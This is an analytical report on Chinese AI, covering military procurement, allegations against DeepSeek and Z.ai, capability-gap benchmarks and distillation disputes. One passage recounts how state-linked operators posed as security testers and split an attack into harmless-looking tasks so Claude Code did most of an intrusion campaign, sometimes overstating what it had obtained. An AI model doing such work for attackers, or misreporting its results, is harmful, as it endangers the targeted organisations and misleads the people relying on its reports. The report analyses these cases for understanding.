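Researchers outside government mostly use Chinese procurement records for evidence about particular products. A military unit publishes a tender (a request for offers), suppliers bid, and an award notice names the winner. The winner then has to deliver the software, the unit has to connect it to its own data, and its officers have to test it, train with it and come to trust it. A tender that names DeepSeek shows that somebody in the PLA wants a tool built on DeepSeek and expects to have the money for it, but not that the tool exists.

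In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. Its reporters found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. They also described the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco presented in February 2025. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

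Speed alone doesn't show that a planning system works well, since a program that assessed every scenario badly could be just as fast. The claim also came from the people who built the system. The P60 is somewhat better evidence because Norinco had a vehicle to show, but arms makers exhibit many products that no army adopts.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nearly 3,000 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They found that many of the winners were private companies and universities from outside the traditional state arms industry. An award is stronger evidence than a tender because a supplier has agreed to do the work. The notices show that the PLA was already regularly buying AI from civilian suppliers, but they end just before DeepSeek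 released R1, so they can't show how widely the PLA adopted that model.

Procurement records can understate or overstate the PLA's use of AI. The PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases off public websites, so outsiders may miss the systems that matter most. But DeepSeek was the most famous Chinese model of 2025, so research teams seeking funding had good reason to name it in their proposals. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a military contractor can also build on its models without the company's help or knowledge.

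Ties between organisations are weaker evidence still. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) lists 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. At least 88 of them, about one in ten, had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. That category covers both a supplier to an army unit and a firm whose only link is to a sanctioned civilian company. Military ties also don't show that a data centre is for military use, because a construction firm with a military customer may also build data centres for online shops.

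### What an official alleged about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior US official went further, telling Reuters on condition of anonymity that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations beyond letting them use its open models. The official said that procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official also accused the company of providing services to PLA research institutions and sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus. Reuters could not verify the procurement figures, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

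The 150 references are the easiest of these claims for an outsider to check. Reuters later found a dozen tenders, which doesn't contradict the official's figure because that figure also covered the defence industry. But a contractor who downloaded the model without the company's help would produce the same kind of reference. To show that the company acted "willingly", the government would need contracts, payments, messages or witnesses. It may have such evidence, but the official's published remarks include none.

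Two months earlier, in April 2025, the House Select Committee on China had gone further and accused DeepSeek of being a covert instrument of the Communist Party, according to The National CIO Review's *U.S. House Links DeepSeek to Chinese Military and Tech Misuse*. But the article says only that the chatbot "may be" secretly harvesting data from American users.

American officials often support such accusations by pointing to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The law gives Beijing a way to demand help from DeepSeek, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has done so or that the company has complied.

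How much evidence is needed depends on the decision. An agency can reasonably avoid storing files on a server that a rival government could search, even without proof that the government has ever searched one. But an official who says a company is already helping an army needs evidence that it is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tries to avoid the question of whether companies are helping by arguing that Chinese systems create openings for Chinese intelligence "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS 2026). If that is right, it is a reason to be cautious about the products, but it isn't evidence of what the companies have done.

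### What ties Z.ai to the security services

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, faces the most specific allegations of any lab. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for allegedly aiding the Chinese military with AI research. The company replied that the decision "lacked factual basis", according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. An Entity List notice normally gives a short reason and no evidence, so outsiders had little to help them judge who was right.

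The same article, by Bloomberg reporters, also cites documents that anyone can examine. Four of Z.ai's founders worked on a research project that ran from 2018 to 2021 and cost 2.94 million yuan, roughly $400,000. It aimed to analyse social media, detect events and map the links between people, and it included a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". One of the two funders was the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which pays for a great deal of ordinary science. The other was the China General Technology Research Institute, which Britain's security service, MI5, accused in September 2026 of having "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency.

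The founders' participation is well documented, because it appears in the project's own 78-page report on a Chinese government website. The project's aims would also suit a spy agency. But the link to the ministry depends on MI5, whose alert doesn't mention Z.ai. It also isn't clear what the founders knew about their funder, and the company existed for only part of the project. The Chinese embassy in London called MI5's allegations "baseless", and neither Z.ai nor the four founders answered Bloomberg's questions.

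Congressional investigators then linked the company to China's military. The chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee released the Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on 20 November. It has an annex entitled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force". The Cyberspace Force is the PLA's cyber operations branch. According to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, the investigators found that people linked to Chinese military hacking units had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times.

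If the visits took place, the officers might have been commissioning hacking tools, attending an ordinary sales demonstration, or asking what foreign hackers could do with Z.ai's models. Any of these would interest American intelligence, but only the first would mean that the company was helping the PLA attack anyone.

The public annex is at most about a page long. The committees were investigating why American businesses use Chinese models, and they requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies are unlikely to know who visits an office in Beijing, so the claim about visits presumably came from elsewhere, perhaps from the classified briefings the committees also received. Their report also has a classified annex. In World Journal's account, Z.ai's denial is about the blacklisting, not the visits.

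### Spies who used American models

The most detailed public account of Chinese state hackers using AI involves an American model. Anthropic published the account in November 2025, two months after it detected a group using its programming assistant, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. The group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, targeted organisations including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

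The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. They also divided the operation into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

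Anthropic could see the requests directly because they passed through its servers, but it inferred that a Chinese state-sponsored group had sent them. The company had high confidence in this inference but published little of the evidence, and some outside security researchers complained that they had no technical details to check. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing how capable its model was and how well the company caught abuse. But Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

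A later case is closer to ordinary intelligence work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a suspected operation by people aligned with the Chinese government, according to a summary by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). Between December 2025 and August 2026, the operators used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. They gathered birth dates, social media accounts and floor plans of religious buildings. American intelligence officials had predicted in 2024 that governments would use generative AI for repression abroad. Their 2026 report largely dropped this subject, among others.

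Public evidence will tend to overstate the share of Chinese hacking operations that depend on American AI. Anthropic has records of how people use Claude and can publish what it finds, but when a hacking unit runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, no company has a log of the requests. These cases therefore don't show that Chinese spies generally prefer American models.

By the autumn of 2026, intruders had broken into several US government systems. Officials said they suspected hackers tied to China, according to a New York Times report of 4 December relayed in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The hackers had allegedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates much of an attack. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system involved was unclassified, and that accounts of the breaches linked Artex specifically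 to intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

The officials' suspicion goes further than the published evidence. The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November, warning that some intruders had gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours. The FBI did not publicly connect the tool to the government breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used Artex against hundreds of organisations. This makes the suspicion more plausible but does not show that the same group attacked the government. Anyone can obtain the tool, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed the story as "politically motivated disinformation". President Trump played down the espionage, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

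Officials also suspect that the intruders' tools relied partly on a model from Z.ai, according to World Journal. The FBI's alert lists that model as one of several that Artex uses. To show which model was running, investigators would need records from the attackers' own machines or equally specific evidence. Even that would not show that Z.ai took part, because anyone can download its open-weight model.

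## How far behind the American frontier are the Chinese labs?

In 2026, estimates of the American lead ranged from zero to a year and a half. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In September, President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year. Most estimates based on published tests fall between four and eight months.

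### What a gap in months measures

Testers measure the gap in months by giving the same tasks to many models and finding when an American model first did as well as the newest Chinese one. If a Chinese model released in April matches an American model from the previous August, the gap is eight months.

The eight-month figure measures how long ago the American labs reached the Chinese labs' current level. The Chinese labs may need more or less time than that to reach today's American level. If an American company released a far stronger model tomorrow, the gap for existing Chinese models would still be eight months, though the difference in ability would have grown.

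How far behind the Chinese labs appear depends on which American model is used for comparison. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June.

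Most comparisons also count only models that companies have released. Labs usually finish a model some time before they release it, and in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Outsiders rarely know how long labs hold finished models, but if American labs typically held theirs for three months and Chinese labs for one, the real gap would be two months longer than the gap between released models.

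### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on servers it rented and tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
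| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |

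V4 came within seven points of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best released model, on six of the nine benchmarks. It trailed by more than thirty points on the other three, which test whether a model can break into deliberately vulnerable programs, rewrite command-line software in another programming language, and work out the rule behind unfamiliar puzzles.

CAISI didn't simply average these percentages, because an average treats a point gained on easy questions like a point gained on hard ones. It used an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the theory's simplest form, each student has one number for ability, θ, each question has one number for difficulty, δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

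p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer adjusts estimates of both until the predicted chances of success match the actual results as closely as possible. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulty scores, and models that solve them get high ability scores. CAISI fitted its chart of progress over time to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

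Under the formula, if one model is more able than another, its odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, however hard. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI converted abilities to a points scale, like chess ratings, on which every additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, each give or take 28 points.

The difference is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task should be 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The same 460 points can produce a very different gap in success rates on easier or harder tasks.

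| V4's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Someone who looks only at school mathematics contests would conclude that the two countries are level, because both models solve nearly every problem and their scores can differ very little.

To turn the score into months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at about V4's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. It also fitted a trend line to each country's best models, and the two lines were roughly eight months apart.

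### Objections to the verdict

DeepSeek had estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI read the benchmark results in DeepSeek's technical report as even more favorable than that estimate, placing V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests, and V4 did worse on the ones DeepSeek had left out.

CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private, so outsiders can't inspect them and have to trust a government body that may have an interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It describes CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but notes that Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant one.

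But private tests are useful because questions on the public internet end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it is unlikely to have run the model badly. V4 also trailed on the hacking benchmark, which is public. It solved less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.5, although CAISI estimated V4's figure from a subset of the tasks.

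The weighting of the tests is a more serious problem than their secrecy. CAISI weighted the five fields equally. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counted for a tenth. Half the weight therefore fell on the three benchmarks where V4 trailed most. That may be the right choice for an agency concerned with hacking, but a company that wants help with chemistry would weight the fields differently and find a smaller gap.

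A single ability score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies across benchmarks. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but scored 199 points lower overall.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4's cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunks of text by which companies charge).

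CAISI's filter makes sense for a buyer choosing between similar products, but it removes the expensive American models against which a Chinese model's price advantage is largest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's testing body, UK AISI, compares V4 with one of the excluded models, Claude Opus 4.5, and finds that they perform about equally well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and V4 cost $0.28.

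### Why other testers get other numbers

UK AISI tested only hacking skills, and found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models from four months earlier. In a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the longer exercise as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and thinks its testing set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do.

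CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. Some of the apparent reduction in the Chinese labs' lag, from eight months in April to six in June, may come from a change of tests, because CAISI had dropped the abstract reasoning puzzles on which V4 had done badly. Prompting also affected the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics questions, and the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

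Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 it published a figure of four months, but for the gap between open-weight and closed models. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google publish some too, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

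Epoch's figures are also less exact than they look. Epoch put the average gap between open and closed models at eight index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, twice the lag that Epoch gives for open models. Labs improve their models in jumps, so points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. The uncertainty range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes Epoch's central estimate of 158 for GPT-5.5.

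| Tester | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with US models, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two open Chinese models with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 on average |
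| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models since January | 4 on average |

### Kimi K3, nearly level and far behind

In July 2026, Kimi K3 came within three points of the top score on Artificial Analysis's index. It also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, was much less favorable.

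The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. The most capable American models were able to run any code on about 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 could not do so on any of them.

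In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest released American models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so even a complete run doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

On ExploitBench, K3 was evidently much closer to the American models of the spring than to the newest ones. A few weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent and Opus 4.8 at 38, though the two sets of results don't match exactly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 in the other. UK AISI and CAISI didn't say how many months behind K3 was. They gave their estimate of its overall hacking ability a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone.

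### Is the gap closing?

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from hacking tests. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026. UK AISI warns that this trend doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. K3's results suggest that open models had not repeated those jumps three months later.

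The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by three months in October 2025 and four months the following spring, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

The autumn's results were mixed. On 5 October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the top Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. However, the percentage gap doesn't measure how many months behind the Chinese labs are, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Later that month Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the leader, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *중국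 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*.

By late November the same Chinese model scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could reach nine months, and attributes this to tighter limits on chips and better defences against distillation. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime and added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Fable 5.2 was also a newer model than the October leader. These scores don't show how much of the gap's growth from three points to 18 came from the new tests and how much from American progress. Epoch AI, which Tom's Hardware also cites, put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, close to the average since 2023.

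Much of the change in the gap depends on timing. The gap looks small just after a Chinese release and large just after an American one, so a single comparison is poor evidence of a trend. Over the two years or so that testers have measured it carefully, the lag has varied within a range of several months, and the Chinese labs have not caught up in every area or fallen far behind.

### What a model gap leaves out

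Two models can get similar scores even if one took far more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index five months later. A country's total compute also limits how many copies of a model it can run at once. With ten times as many chips as its rival, a government could use ten times as many copies to search for software flaws, even if the rival's model were just as good.

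Other resources matter less than they may seem to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian examines several supposed Chinese advantages and finds most of them overstated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but extra electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements, which would explain why many of them feel the US is losing its lead even though benchmarks still show one.

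A lead at the frontier also does not determine whose models people use. A firm that wants to sort invoices may prefer a cheap model that is eight months behind. Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a CNAS report that the Chinese news site Huxiu translated in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

The same report puts Chinese systems three to 12 months behind. It judges that they can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses have so far kept armed forces from deploying them widely. Slow adoption can also cancel out a lead. If American commanders use a two-year-old model, an eight-month lead in the laboratory gives them no advantage over a Chinese unit that adopted a newer one.

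## How much of China's progress is copied from American models?

Chinese labs have stayed within several months of the American frontier with far less compute, and American officials increasingly attribute this to copying. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, as Chan reported. If he is right, American companies could stall their Chinese rivals by blocking their access to American models. But blocking access would inconvenience American customers and slow the Chinese labs only a little if the labs owe most of their progress to their own engineering.

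### What a student model can learn

Distillation originally meant training a student model to reproduce all the probabilities a teacher model gives to its possible outputs, which an outsider can't do. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described this method in 2015. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. After "The patient's fever suggests an", a teacher might give 0.7 to "infection", 0.2 to "inflammation" and 0.1 to everything else. A student trained on all of these numbers also learns that "inflammation" is a reasonable second choice.

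API customers normally see only the text a model produces, so Chinese labs can train only on that text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls such text synthetic data. Lambert has worked on Olmo, an American family of open models.

A student model learns more from a teacher model's reasoning traces, the working the teacher writes before it answers, than from its answers alone. A trace shows how to split up a problem, check a step and recover from a mistake, and the student can use those methods on other questions. A bare answer such as "14" teaches it little beyond that one question. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing users the traces of its Gemini models.

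Imitation can also be shallow. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style and little of its factual knowledge.

Labs therefore use reinforcement learning after imitation. A model attempts problems that a program can grade, and training makes its successful methods more likely. In DeepSeek's version, GRPO, the model tries each problem several times. The program subtracts the group's average grade from each attempt's grade and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, the right answers score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

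Copied examples help most when a model still fails nearly every problem. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem gets at least one right answer in about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts. If studying a teacher's solutions raises that chance to 20 per cent, it gets at least one right answer in 83 per cent of groups. After that, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and the lab has to supply the chips, the problems and a marking program that the model can't fool. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that these three things are the real bottlenecks and that the large gains come at this stage.

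DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a smaller model can gain from copying a larger one. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning instead, it solved only 47 per cent. Smaller models benefit less from copying, however. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on R1's answers solved 28.9 per cent.

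### Ordinary within a company, contested between rivals

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Bessent's "never" is too strong, because a distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once better than its largest, Opus, and thinks that good distillation from Opus was much of the reason.

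The dispute between rivals is mostly about permission. American companies' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and Anthropic doesn't sell access in China at all. Distillation itself isn't illegal, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out, though using a stolen payment card to get access is a crime. Anthropic reserves the word "illicit" for covert, unauthorised copying on a large scale, which sometimes involves fake accounts or stolen cards.

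American developers have also trained on rivals' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI pointed to Elon Musk's admission, under cross-examination, that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes American labs as distilling from people, because they pay experts through firms such as Scale and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The comparison fairly describes the training data, but the experts agreed to sell their work.

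### How the accusation grew

In early 2025, soon after R1 made DeepSeek famous, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated. It alleged that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's models into outputting their hidden reasoning, but it didn't publish the evidence.

A year later the companies began giving figures. In February 2026 Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three labs of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to have Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

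Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that runs the servers is well placed to know who uses them, but outsiders haven't seen the logs. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports export controls. It used the same post to argue that the labs' rapid progress doesn't show that the controls have failed.

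On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, endorsed the accusation in a memo. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

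NSA, CISA and FBI were much more specific in their 8 September advisory. They named the six labs, listed the American models each had allegedly copied, and judged that Beijing probably knew. They estimated that the alleged copying had involved billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

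The agencies say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation was central to the labs' work. But scale shows only how much the labs wanted the data. To show that distillation was central, the agencies would need to know how much worse the models would have been without it, and the advisory doesn't make that comparison.

### The dates don't fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek took data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the twelve models existed.

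| American model | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March–April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
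| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The agencies also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI never used. They may mean GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, so later versions can account for the list. (The table leaves out an experimental V3.2 that appeared on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5.) But later versions can't account for the stated period, because nobody could have copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. Either the campaign continued into the autumn or some of the models don't belong on the list. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, though M2 also had later versions.

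Given these errors, most of the list can't explain the original R1, the model that alarmed Washington, though the copying may still have happened. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher model for R1's reasoning.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and DeepSeek calculated it by pricing about 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is a poor guide to what V3 cost to develop, with or without distillation. But the missing costs can't include data from models released in 2025, because V3 came before them.

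Lambert disputes another of the advisory's claims, that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, less than seven weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, so Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so somebody may well have collected such data. Moonshot could have added some of it late in training or saved it for its next model.

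### What Beijing and the labs reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common, neutral practice that American companies also use. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry thinks calling the practice an attack shows American anxiety and a double standard. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. Only the Foreign Ministry addressed where the progress came from, since a lab that had copied Claude on a large scale could still truthfully say that distillation is common.

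DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. DeepSeek had addressed part of the charge a year earlier, when it told the referees of its R1 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some of the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by other AI systems.

The R1 paper offers evidence both for and against the claim that DeepSeek copied American models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack, and noted that the paper describes using external data. But DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. Its score on the AIME, a maths exam, rose from about 16 to 71 per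 cent, not far below R1's. R1-Zero's writing was harder to read than R1's and sometimes mixed languages.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering can't have come from a chatbot's answers. While a model generates text, it stores data about all the text so far, which takes up a lot of chip memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, published in May 2024, compresses this data. The company reported that its first model to use the method needed 93 per cent less memory for the data than its predecessor. It had published GRPO in February 2024. Both came before the campaigns that the agencies describe, and Epoch AI cites them as signs of great research taste.

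### How much could the copied data contribute?

Lambert assumes that each exchange in Anthropic's February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would then total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's would total 1.5 to 4 billion.

| Data | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude, to February 2026 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Enough to distil R1 into a smaller model | 4 billion |
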